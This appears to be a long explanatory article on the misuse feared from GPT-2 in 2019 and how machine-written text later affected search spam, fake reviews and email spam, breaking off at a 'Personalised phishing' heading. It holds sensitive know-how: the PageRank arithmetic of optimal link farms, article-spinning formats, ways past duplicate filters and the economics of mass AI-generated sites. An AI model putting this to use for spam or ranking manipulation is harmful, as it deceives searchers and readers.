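# Spam, search manipulation and fake consensus: the misuse feared from early text generators, and the 2019 debate over releasing GPT-2

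## GPT-2 and the misuses OpenAI named

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, a San Francisco research company, announced it on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications*. The largest version could continue a news story, a product review or a piece of fiction for a page or more in passable English. OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the program but withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to deceive others in bulk. It released the rest in stages until November. The decision started a dispute among AI researchers over how dangerous fluent machine-written text was and whether a laboratory should withhold such a program.

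People who worried about GPT-2 that year feared that someone could use it to fill websites with text to climb the search rankings, send spam and post fake reviews in bulk, or run crowds of automated accounts that fake public agreement. All of these practices were older than GPT-2, and people or crude software had written the text.

### How the model writes

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. After "The room was clean and the staff were", a good model rates "friendly" as likely, "rude" as less likely and "parallel" as next to impossible. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, start from a standard formula for this. The probability of a whole text x, made up of the symbols s₁ to sₙ, is a product of next-symbol predictions:

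p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". A program that predicts the next symbol well can therefore estimate how likely any text is and produce likely texts. GPT-2's symbols come from a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces, in which common words are whole and rare ones are split into fragments. It can process at most 1,024 pieces at a time, or roughly 700 words of English.

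The predictions come from a neural network, a large set of connections, each with an adjustable number that sets its strength. These numbers are the model's parameters, and their values after training are its weights. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, compares the training to a game of guess the missing word. The model receives a stretch of text, predicts what comes next, and adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the supply of training text is about as large as the web.

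Radford and colleagues tried Common Crawl, the standard public archive of web pages, but found much of it unintelligible. Instead, they collected pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 "karma", the site's score of users' approval. This gave them 45 million links. After they removed duplicates, cleaned the text and took out Wikipedia, they had a little over 8 million documents, totalling 40 gigabytes, none from a link later than December 2017. GPT-2 therefore learned from pages that at least a few people had thought worth sharing, which probably helps explain why its ordinary style resembles competent web journalism.

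OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2 on this text. It later noted alongside the published code that its original parameter counts were wrong "due to an error", so papers and posts from early 2019 give lower counts for the three smaller models than later ones do. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's November report, uses the corrected counts.

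| Corrected size | Size in early 2019 texts | Layers in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 117M | 12 |
| 355 million | 345M | 24 |
| 774 million | 762M | 36 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5B (1,542M) | 48 |

A would-be misuser needs the model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model as often as their computers allow, and can alter it. In February OpenAI released the smallest model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models' weights, the training text and the training code.

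To generate text with GPT-2, a user supplies an opening, called the prompt. The program calculates probabilities for the next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking the word is called sampling. A program that always picks the most likely word tends to repeat itself, while one that draws from the entire vocabulary occasionally picks an absurd word and has to continue from it. Top-k sampling, which OpenAI used for the samples in its post, restricts the draw to the k most likely words. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, restricts it to the smallest set of words whose probabilities reach a chosen total, so the set shrinks when the next word is nearly certain and grows when many words would fit. Suppose the model gives "friendly" a probability of 0.5, "helpful" 0.3 and "rude" 0.1, with all other words sharing the remainder. Top-k with k = 2 allows only "friendly" and "helpful",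 while nucleus sampling with a total of 0.9 also allows "rude". Another setting, temperature, makes the draw more or less random overall.

The model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different text every time. This is a large part of the appeal for a spammer, who can produce a thousand different reviews with no more thought than it takes to produce one.

The other tool is fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text so that it writes in that style or on that subject. This often takes much less data and computing than training a model from scratch. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could then write reviews for a given product category and star rating, an ability directly relevant to fraud.

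### How good the text was

The best-known sample began with a prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2's continuation names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn", gives them four horns, and credits their discovery to Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Shevlane points out that the model had learned what a scientist working in the Andes might be called and where he might be employed.

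The quality of GPT-2's samples varied by subject. On subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, OpenAI judged about half of the samples reasonable. On technical or obscure subjects, the model could do badly. OpenAI had seen it repeat itself, change topic suddenly and make errors of common sense, such as describing fires that burned under water. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the published samples by hand, but believed they were fairly representative.

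"About half" is a loose figure. OpenAI did not define "reasonable", say how many samples it had looked at, or report any outside judges. The figure is best read as the impression of people who had been experimenting with the model for months.

GPT-2 did poorly on tests of factual accuracy. The largest version answered 4.1% of short factual questions correctly when Radford and colleagues tested it, while systems that looked the answers up in documents managed 30 to 50%. Even on the 1% of questions where it gave its answers the highest probability, it was right only 63.1% of the time. It named California as the largest American state by land mass. Its summaries of news articles scored barely above three sentences taken at random from the same article, and they confused details such as how many cars had been in a crash. Radford and colleagues concluded that, for practical purposes, its performance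 on tasks it had not specifically trained for was "still far from use-able". In its model card, a short statement of a model's limits that the model-hosting company Hugging Face reproduces, OpenAI warns that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

These failings matter much more for honest uses than for dishonest ones. The only fact a fake review has to get right is the kind of product. The bad half of the samples is a bigger problem for dishonest users, but how big depends on whether someone has to read the output before it goes out. A fraudster writing to a chosen victim needs a letter that stays on its subject, and as late as November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues judged it still difficult to get consistently convincing template messages without a good deal of human supervision. Someone who posts ten thousand comments can do without that supervision if they lose nothing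 when five thousand are nonsense.

GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so anyone can now generate far better text than the model OpenAI withheld in 2019 could.

### Where the worry came from

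OpenAI had been thinking about misuse before it had GPT-2. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford, described what criminals, propagandists and hostile states might do with AI over the next five years. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later signed the GPT-2 announcement, as did Miles Brundage.

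Their reasoning starts from two properties of software. A system is efficient, in their sense, if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computers or more copies get more of the task done. Where an attack depends on human labour, a system with both properties changes who can carry it out and how often. It also makes it worthwhile to attack victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

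Brundage and colleagues' main example was phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract money or passwords. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to a large number of people because very few fall for it. Spear phishing works better, but someone has to research each victim and write a message for them. If software does both, an attacker can send tailored messages to many people. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tweets to match a target's interests, and a high share of the recipients clicked the link. But Brundage and colleagues said they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

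They also described something close to fake consensus, writing that AI would help people mislead the public about "the degree of support for certain perspectives". At the time, most political bots were either simple scripts or groups of accounts with a human operator. They also described "denial-of-information" attacks, in which bots fill a channel with so much noise that real information becomes hard to find. They left open whether political bots actually changed anyone's opinion.

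The same authors raised but did not answer the question of whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay their findings, as computer security researchers do when they keep quiet about a flaw until the software's makers have had time to fix it. Soon afterwards OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the company's principles, in which it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". GPT-2 was the first model for which OpenAI acted on that prediction.

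People inside OpenAI seem to have been most alarmed by political fakery. A senior staff member told Shevlane that colleagues had called the model "deep fakes for text", after the face-swapped videos that had begun to spread in late 2017. This person remembered sitting in an airport and generating false news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. They also remembered people saying that OpenAI should not release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. None of these recollections involved commercial spam.

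### What OpenAI listed in February 2019

The announcement has the same emphasis. OpenAI imagined that people could use models like GPT-2 to:

- write news stories that mislead their readers
- pass themselves off as someone else on the internet
- fill social media with abusive or faked content, produced by machine
- turn out spam and phishing messages in the same way

OpenAI allowed for other misuses that nobody had yet thought of, and it also listed beneficial uses, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition.

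OpenAI's list does not mention manipulating search rankings. It pairs "spam" with phishing, which suggests messages sent to people's inboxes rather than web pages written for search engines. The list at most implies fake consensus. A network of invented supporters would count as "faked content" on social media, but OpenAI did not describe one. A few lines later it did discuss fake accounts, but its concern was trolls who use them to frighten people out of speaking. The same accounts could also be used to fake public support, though that is a different harm.

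OpenAI also left out fake reviews, even though it had just shown how to make them. In a May update to the post, however, it named the review generator among the proofs of concept it had considered when deciding what to release next.

By November OpenAI had named a wider range of misuses. Solaiman and colleagues give tools for webspam, meaning pages made to deceive search engines, as an example of what a moderately skilled programmer might build with a language model. They also mention spambots for forums and social media, and online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, where each message earns little and the volume is high. These are passing references in a document mostly about disinformation, detection and bias. Judging the February 2019 decision by what later happened to search results therefore means applying a test that OpenAI had not set itself at the time.

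### The price of text

These fears all rest on the idea that models like GPT-2 would make fluent, varied text cheaper to produce. Before such models, that kind of text needed a writer, who usually had to be paid. Software could send one message a million times or swap synonyms in a template, but the copies resembled one another, which gave filters a pattern to match. OpenAI considered GPT-2 alongside recent work on synthetic images, audio and video, and concluded that technology was "reducing the cost of generating fake content".

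Cheaper text could change how much deception there is, as well as who profits from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fake review earns the seller 50 cents on average. If a writer charges a dollar per review, no seller will order one. If a model writes it for a tenth of a cent, the seller can order as many as the site will carry and still profit even if half of them are bad. Schemes that earned too little to cover the cost of a human writer become profitable.

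The sum covers only the writing, though. A spammer also needs addresses and a way past the filters, and a fake reviewer needs accounts that look like they belong to customers. Brundage and colleagues observed that spam was a smaller nuisance than it might have been, partly because the big email providers run sophisticated filters. The effect of cheaper writing on each of these trades depends on how much of its cost had been writing, and that share differs between a website, an email campaign and a crowd of invented citizens.

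## How machine-written sites could raise search rankings

Website owners can use text to cheat a search engine in two ways. In content spam, they publish a page for every phrase people might search for and collect advertising money from visitors. In link spam, they publish pages only to link to a page they want to promote, and nobody has to read them. Both methods require many pages of text. Link spam is easier to analyse because it exploits a published formula.

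### PageRank

Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed PageRank at Stanford University in 1996, before they founded Google. It estimates a page's importance from the links to it, giving more weight to links from important pages. Google has since added many other ranking signals, but PageRank is the one that link spammers set out to inflate.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

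PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages on the web. Σ is the sum over every page q that links to p. PR(q) is the score of q and L(q) is the number of links on it, so each page's score is split equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85.

The score PR(p) is the share of time that someone clicking on links at random forever would spend on page p. At each step, they have an 85% chance of following a link on the current page and a 15% chance of jumping to a random page anywhere on the web. The shares add up to 1, so the average score across all N pages is 1/N.

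Even a page that nobody links to gets a score of (1 − d)/N, which is 15% of the average, because the random jumps occasionally land on it. A link farm uses links to pass these small scores from many pages to one.

### The arithmetic of a link farm

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how a spammer should arrange links. The spammer has one target page and k other pages, which they call boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all k boosting pages and nothing else. The calculation below assumes that no outside page links to any of these pages, and that the search engine has indexed them all and ranks by plain PageRank with no penalties.

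Call the target's score t. The boosting pages are all in the same position, so they share one score, b.

1. A boosting page receives one link, from the target, which splits its vote k ways: b = (1 − d)/N + d·t/k
2. The target receives k undivided votes: t = (1 − d)/N + d·k·b
3. Replacing b in the target's equation gives t = (1 − d)/N + d·k·(1 − d)/N + d²·t
4. Collecting t on the left gives (1 − d²)·t = (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N
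5. Since 1 − d² equals (1 − d)(1 + d), the factor (1 − d) cancels, leaving t = (1 + dk)/((1 + d)N)

With d = 0.85 and 1,000 boosting pages, t is 851/1.85 divided by N, or about 460 times the score of the average page.

The farm only redistributes score among its pages. Together, its 1,001 pages hold 1,001 times the average, the same as 1,001 ordinary pages would. The target has 460 of that, and each boosting page keeps about 0.54. The target's links back to the boosting pages raise its score considerably, because those pages return most of the score they receive. If the target linked out of the farm instead, it would have only about 128 times the average. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, although a target that links back to only some of the boosting pages does equally well.

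Links from outside raise a target's score far more than extra pages do. By their formula, an outside link that passes on as much score as an average page has in total helps the target as much as 6.7 more boosting pages. Spammers therefore try to get links into web directories and unmoderated message boards. They can also team up. If two spammers, each with 1,000 boosting pages, link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the boosting pages, both targets rise from 460 to 851 times the average score.

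Scores on the web are very unequal, so even 460 times the average is far below the scores of the top sites. In the crawl of 31 million sites that Gyöngyi and colleagues studied, the top 86 sites held 5% of the total score, or about 18,000 times the average each. A farm would need roughly 39,000 boosting pages to match one of them. The comparison is loose, since that crawl scored whole sites and the farm formula scores single pages, but it shows why spammers would want so many pages. Few businesses could pay people to write that many unread pages.

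### Why a big farm stopped being enough

The easiest way to fill a farm is to put the same text on every page, so search engines look for copies. A common method cuts each page into overlapping runs of a few words, turns each run into a number, and treats pages that share most of their numbers as near-duplicates. Even this is slow at the scale of the whole web. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) showed that a 64-bit fingerprint per page was enough to find near-duplicates among 8 billion pages. Similar pages get fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. If a search engine keeps one of 1,000 identical boosting pages and drops the rest, k falls to 1, and the formula gives the target the same score as an average page.

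TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, removes the farm's other source of score, the minimum that every page gets automatically. It gives a starting score only to a small set of sites that a person has checked, and links pass that score on to other pages. For a farm with no links from outside, the (1 − d)/N terms vanish and step 3 above becomes t = d²·t, so t must be zero however many boosting pages the farm has.

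They tested the idea using 178 trusted sites as the starting point and pages that the search engine AltaVista had collected by August 2003. They sorted all the sites by score, divided the ranking into 20 groups and checked a sample from each group by hand. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest group were spam, and the share reached 50% further down. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained practically no spam. One of them did all the checking, which they acknowledged could bias the result. The method also has a known weakness, which is that spammers can gain trust by getting a link onto a trusted message board, or by putting up useful pages to attract links and hiding links to spam among them.

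In 2007 Google began penalising sites that sold links. Its Panda update of 2011 and the later Penguin update pushed down pages with duplicate or manipulated content. In 2022 it introduced a "helpful content system", meant to favour pages written for people over pages written for search engines. Link farms also tend to be detectable because their pages form unusually dense clusters.

Most of these defences don't depend on how well a page reads. A language model can help a spammer get past the duplicate filter and perhaps the judgements of quality, but it can't supply links from trusted sites.

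### Article spinning

Spammers had an answer to duplicate filters long before GPT-2. Article spinning is the use of software to turn one article into many by swapping words for synonyms. Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning* (2018) shows the format that the software uses, in which each set of braces holds the alternatives for one word:

The {cat|feline|kitty} {walked|strolled|wandered} into the {house|home|shelter}

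Choosing one word from each set gives 27 different sentences. A whole article has more versions than any spammer could post.

In *DSpin*, Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014) reverse-engineered The Best Spinner, reportedly the most popular of these tools, which cost $77 a year and relied on a dictionary of 750,114 synonyms. Its manual advised changing at least one word in four, because the popular duplicate checkers compared runs of four or more words, and changing words that often leaves few runs intact.

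The spinner was one step in a largely automatic process. A spammer's software picked an article from an online directory, often on a subject unrelated to the promoted site. The spinner produced variations of it and ran them through a plagiarism checker. Other software then posted them, with links to the promoted site, to hundreds of wikis and blogs through intermediary servers that hid their origin. Zhang and colleagues found English articles of this kind on German and Japanese wikis. In a collection of 427,881 pages from heavily abused wikis, 52% of the English content pages were spun.

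The results read badly. A writer for the marketing company Thryv found a stolen sentence about countertop doors that roll up out of the way, "minimizing overhead interference". In the spun copy, that phrase became "decreasing the queen's disturbance".

Spinning also left a trace, because any word that wasn't in the tool's dictionary stayed the same in every version. Zhang and colleagues extracted the dictionary from the program, ignored every word the spinner could have changed, and compared what remained. Articles spun from the same original then matched.

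### What a language model adds

A language model leaves nothing of this sort to compare, because it doesn't start from an existing article or swap words from a list, and it produces a different text each time it is given the same headline. If a duplicate filter compares 1,000 such pages, they all appear original. The farm's k pages still give the target (1 + dk)/((1 + d)N) under plain PageRank, and still give it nothing under TrustRank if no outside page links in. The model only makes the search engine more likely to count all k pages.

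Language models saved spammers less money than the 2019 debate tended to assume. Zhang and colleagues found sellers who would spin and post 500 articles for $5, or a cent each, so text for webspam was already almost free if it didn't have to read well. GPT-2 and similar models could produce readable text for close to the same price.

Text quality matters more for content spam than for link spam. A page that exists only to boost another site's ranking has to get past the spam filters, but nobody reads it, so its text can be nearly as bad as the filters allow. A page meant to attract visitors has to pass for a good answer in the search engine's ranking and then hold a person's attention long enough for them to see or click an advertisement. Before 2019, that usually took a human writer. If machine-written sites were going to change search results, they would most likely do it with pages that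 ranked in their own right.

### Two demonstrations from 2019

Kristin Tynski of Fractl, a marketing agency, created ThisMarketingBlogDoesNotExist.com to show what such a site would look like. Fractl wrote 30 headlines and fed them to Grover, a news-writing model that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had put online for studying machine-written news. VentureBeat's *AI-generated fake content could unleash a virtual arms race* reports that the whole site took about an hour of Tynski's time. It had articles such as "What Photo Filters are Best for Instagram Marketing?" and an author, Barry Tyree, whose portrait was also computer-generated.

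The articles were fluent but largely made up. The one on photo filters recommends filters that don't exist and quotes a director of communications at *National Recording Technician*, an invented magazine. Tynski thought the text "passable to someone just skimming", which is roughly as good as such a page needs to be.

Tynski told The Verge that such tools let people create content "at essentially unlimited scale", and wrote that they would make article spinning "look like child's play". Mike Blumenthal, a search consultant, agreed that spammers would adopt the tools because they could "drive the cost of this content production way down". But he was less worried about the consequences, saying that Google had a long record of adapting and that people were increasingly asking voice assistants, which need only a few good answers instead of a page of links. Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's creators,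 pointed out that their own software could spot Grover's text with 92% accuracy. Google wouldn't say whether it was working on anything similar.

Neither The Verge nor VentureBeat reported that the site had ranked for anything. A year later, MarketMuse's *Why AI Generated Content Won’t Break The Web* examined its performance. The post quotes an unattributed description of the site as 600 pages that took 20 minutes to generate, possibly a later and larger version than the one VentureBeat saw. According to the same description, the site had links from more than 200 other domains and about 60 visits a month from search. MarketMuse found that five search phrases brought in practically all of the traffic. The phrases it lists include "does not exist" and "262an blog", which have no marketing value. Nearly all the links went to the home page, and many came from press coverage of the experiment.

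MarketMuse sells software for planning and writing web content under human direction, so it had a commercial reason to find that unattended AI text fails, and its traffic figures were estimates. Still, the articles on Fractl's site did poorly in search even though the site had genuine links from the press, which most spammers would want. Fractl doesn't seem to have been trying very hard to rank, so the result is better evidence about AI text alone on a new site than about what a determined spammer could have done.

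Surya Dantuluri, a programmer, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on hundreds of thousands of news articles. *NotRealNews.net*, his account of the project, describes running the model in Google's online programming notebooks, spread over eight Google accounts. The articles went to four Raspberry Pis, hobbyist computers about the size of a playing card, which published them as blogs. Over seven months, the blogs began linking to one another.

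By Dantuluri's count, the network reached 12 million impressions. An impression usually means a post or link appeared on someone's screen, whether or not they clicked. He attributes the impressions to Facebook, Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, and none to search engines, so the blogs' links to one another may have done nothing for their rankings. The articles spread because people shared them. Stories about local politics did well in Facebook groups, where many users passed them on for the headline and picture, and Dantuluri believes very few read to the end. He describes the small model's writing as barely coherent.

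He now presents the project as a test of whether a small model could spread fake news cheaply, and writes that he later had the pages removed from search indexes because of safety concerns. But at the time, the site's "about" page presented it as a showcase of how the company's algorithms could help journalists write quickly, according to a Futurism article that EISMD reposted. Nobody else appears to have checked the traffic figures, so they are best taken as one person's recollection. If they are roughly right, a model that OpenAI considered safe to release was good enough for an audience that read only headlines.

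### Search results after GPT-2

The flood that Tynski predicted didn't arrive in 2019. Google (2020) wrote in its webspam report for that year that it was discovering more than 25 billion spammy pages a day. Even a few million pages from GPT-2 would have been hard to notice among them. Google also reported that its systems caught more than 90% of link spam and that over 99% of visits from its results were free of spam.

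The same report says that sites with automatically generated or copied text had been increasing for "the last few years", so the increase had begun before anyone outside OpenAI could use GPT-2. Google claimed to have cut the effect of such sites on its users by more than 60% compared with 2018. It did not explain how it measured the effect, and a search company has good reason to make its own filters look effective. Still, the claim suggests that Google didn't think it had begun to lose control in 2019.

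In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Tay and colleagues at Google ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, on a random sample of 500 million English web pages. They found a burst in the monthly share of high-scoring pages at the beginning of 2019, and suggested that maturing text-generation technology might be one reason.

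The timing makes GPT-2 an unlikely cause, since only its smallest version was available so early in the year. The pages themselves point elsewhere too. When Bahri and colleagues inspected the ones with the highest scores, they found:

- text that looked as if software had translated it out of English and back again
- sites selling essays to students, some of it perhaps machine-written but not necessarily by neural networks
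- strings of search keywords with no grammar to connect them
- pornographic pages with long passages of hidden nonsense, probably there for search engines to read

These are the older methods of webspam. The detector had been trained to tell GPT-2's output from human writing, and on the open web it mostly picked out bad writing. Two people rated a sample of pages for language quality, and the detector's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A filter that the researchers had trained on spam emails had a correlation of 0.45. The sample had only 105 pages, all of them long. Even so, the result gave search engines a way to find poor text without having people label examples first.

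In Communications of the ACM (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, described a ring of fake websites claiming that the actress Mayim Bialek was selling cannabis gummies. She publicly denied it in March 2022, but several of the sites were still up eleven months later. Marcus thought some of the stories read like GPT-2's work, but he couldn't tell whether they were. He expected newer models to let people produce such rings in bulk, with the fake sites linking to one another to raise their search rankings, as in a link farm.

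### Google's rules

By then ChatGPT had made much better text available to anyone with a browser, and Google had to decide whether machine-written pages were spam in themselves. In February 2023, Google (2023) said that using automation, including AI, broke its spam policies only if the primary purpose was to manipulate rankings. Google said it had held this position for years, but Search Engine Land's *Google’s shifting approach to AI content* describes a change in the company's official position, which had earlier treated AI-written content as spam.

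In March 2024 Google went further and added a rule against what it called scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help people. DropInBlog, which sells blogging software, quotes the rule as applying "no matter whether content is produced through automation, human efforts, or some combination". Google also changed its core ranking systems at the same time to make unoriginal text less visible, according to SmartLink Solutions, a marketing firm.

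Under this wording, Google does not have to prove who or what wrote a page. It also treats a thousand pages by underpaid writers the same as a thousand by a language model, which makes sense if the harm to the searcher is the same. But Google has to judge what the pages are for, which gives honest owners of dull websites reason to worry.

Some of Google's problems at the time had little to do with who wrote the text. Lily Ray, a search specialist interviewed in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024), traced a wave of spam to Google's 2023 decision to rank forums and other user-written pages higher. Spammers posted their links on those pages. Others rented space on respected publishers' websites to benefit from their reputation. Both tricks avoid the obstacle that TrustRank poses to link farms, because the spammer starts on a site the search engine already trusts.

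Confino also reports on a German study of searches for product reviews. Higher-ranked pages tended to have worse text and more affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something. Google did better than Bing and DuckDuckGo, and better than it had a year before. The researchers wrote that the line between harmless pages and spam was becoming blurry and expected generative AI to make this worse. Google objected that product reviews are a small part of what people search for, which is true, but they are also where a high ranking earns a site the most money.

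The problem continued after the new rule. Later in 2024, Eaton's *Google Searches Prefer AI Spam to Real Content* described an investigation by the magazine WIRED that found articles AI had reworded from other publications ranking above the originals. Spinning software used to produce reworded articles too, but the AI versions read properly.

### How many machine-written sites there are

Estimates of how much of this text reaches searchers come mainly from companies with something to sell. A study by Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, found that the share of AI-written pages among Google's top 20 results rose from 2.4% in 2019 to just over 11% by 2024, according to the newsletter The Tynan Files. Hardly anyone was publishing text from language models in 2019, so much of the 2.4% may be human writing that the detector misjudged. If the detector still makes mistakes at the same rate,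 the true figure for 2024 would be nearer 9%. The rise is probably real, since a constant error rate couldn't produce it. Not all of the 11% is spam, because the count includes any page that the software attributes to a machine, useful or not.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has found 3,000 "AI content farms", with about 500 more appearing every month, according to Winsome Marketing. At that pace the total would double in six months. Tom's Guide's *The internet is dying* describes one network, AutoBait, whose more than 200 sites look like ordinary lifestyle blogs or news pages but exist to earn advertising revenue. Neither figure measures how many people visit, so a site with no readers counts as much as one at the top of Google's results. One operator can also own hundreds of sites.

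Something Inc., a web agency, describes one site with more than 850,000 AI-generated addresses in a single directory. The site disappeared from Google's index soon after Futurism published an article about it. The agency infers from the timing that Google's automatic filters had not dealt with the site and that a person at Google intervened after the article.

People who have run such sites mostly report a quick rise and then a fall. A developer writing on longform.social used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to generate software reviews. The pages did well in Google until he published more than 600 at once, and then the site's traffic fell. Lakhani, a search marketing writer, recounts an experiment in which mass-produced AI sites ranked briefly and then stopped, and nothing their owner tried restored their rankings. Another experimenter, in *I built a 60,000 page AI website for $10*, has seen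 this pattern repeatedly and expects new sites to lose their traffic over a few months as Google's reviewers and updates catch up with them.

These are anecdotes, and spammers whose sites still earn money have good reason not to write about them. But the anecdotes fit MarketMuse's estimate that the small amount of search traffic to Fractl's blog also rose and then fell. A spammer may earn enough before the fall. Sixty thousand pages for $10 is about a sixtieth of a cent each, compared with one cent for a spun article in the early 2010s, although the older price included posting it. If a site earns a few dollars a week from advertising, an owner who spent $10 on it can lose it after a month and still make a profit.

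Link farms have also survived, and some now use AI-written articles. Robertson's *A perfect example of backlink spam* examines a website with many links from domains that Ahrefs, a search analysis company, rated as authoritative. The links were in AI-written articles with titles such as "Top 5 Coloring Pages for Kids", and by Ahrefs' figures none of the articles had any search traffic. They were boosting pages in the sense of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, placed on domains that already had some standing. An opinion piece in Search Engine Journal argues that Google is losing to this combination of AI text with private blog networks and expired domains. A private blog network is a set of blogs that one owner runs for their links. An expired domain is an address that its previous owner let lapse, and old links may still point to it. The methods the piece describes focus on getting links from outside,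 as the arithmetic suggests they should.

### Writing for AI assistants

Some site owners now write for AI assistants as well as for search engines. A page can affect an assistant's answer if it ends up in the text used to train the model, or if the assistant finds it while searching the web. The $10 website was partly a test of how easily a page could reach an assistant in these ways. It consisted of pages of statistics, invented on request, covering 200 countries. No other site linked to it, yet OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects web pages for the company, requested pages from it 30,000 times in 12 hours. The Reddit votes used to select GPT-2's training text were a crude test of human approval. A crawler that visits a site with no links to it applies no such test, although the company may still discard the pages later. The number of requests also doesn't show whether any assistant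 repeated anything from the site. Blumenthal hoped that assistants would make bulk spam less of a problem, but that depends on how they choose the few answers they give. A spammer who gets into one of those answers doesn't have to compete with other results on the page.

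## Bulk spam, phishing and fake reviews

A spam page has to rank in search results before anyone sees it. A spammer who sends email chooses the recipients instead, and can estimate what each message is worth:

profit per message = response rate × income per response − cost of sending − cost of handling replies

The formula leaves out the cost of writing because one text can go to millions of people. Figures from a real campaign show that this cost is small.

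### What a spam campaign earned

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for its criminal operators, to measure how people responded to spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed orders to the senders, and they changed the links in those orders. Anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded what they tried to buy and showed an error page at the checkout. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in the spring of 2008.

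| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the senders had orders to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. Pharmacies of this kind typically paid the spammer about half, or roughly $3.90 per million. Sending services reportedly charged just under $80 per million, so a spammer who hired one would have lost about $76 per million. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the network and estimated that the full network could sell some $3.5 million worth of pills a year.

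If a copywriter had charged $100 for the email, that would have added 29 cents per million to the cost of the messages the researchers saw, and less than half a cent per million across the whole network, so free text would have saved the spammer almost nothing. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a very small sample, but the cost of writing would still be trivial if the true response rate were ten times higher or lower.

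Cheaper text can therefore help a spammer only by changing something else in the formula. The spammer might use it to get more messages past the filters, make each message more persuasive, or answer the people who reply.

### Getting past the filters

Filters stopped nearly all of Storm's pharmacy spam. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 7 of every 100,000 messages into the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none. If better wording had doubled the number of messages that got through, it might have doubled the spammer's income at no extra cost.

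But filters also look at where a message comes from. Of the computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared at some point on a shared blacklist of spam senders, and new wording doesn't get a message past a blacklist. Storm's templates also already made every message different by filling in subject lines and other details from lists, much as article spinners swapped synonyms. A language model could do this better because it can rewrite the whole message.

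Many spammers now seem to use language models. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between early 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email, but people must have written practically all spam sent before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The researchers used those older emails to check how often detection software mistook human writing for a machine's. By April 2025, their most precise method attributed at least 51% of the spam to language models. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, the figure was 14%.

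Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the AI-written emails as more formal and more grammatical than the rest. Some were rewordings of one another, and attackers appeared to be testing which versions got past defences and drew the most clicks. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

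The difference between 51% and 14% is what the formula would predict. A spammer sending millions of copies gains from having many versions, while a fraudster after one large payment can take the time to write the email personally. The sample is limited to emails that Barracuda caught, mostly addressed to people in countries where English is widely spoken. It also shows only the share of spam that machines wrote, which could rise to 100% without anyone receiving more spam or losing more money to it.

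### Personalised phishing

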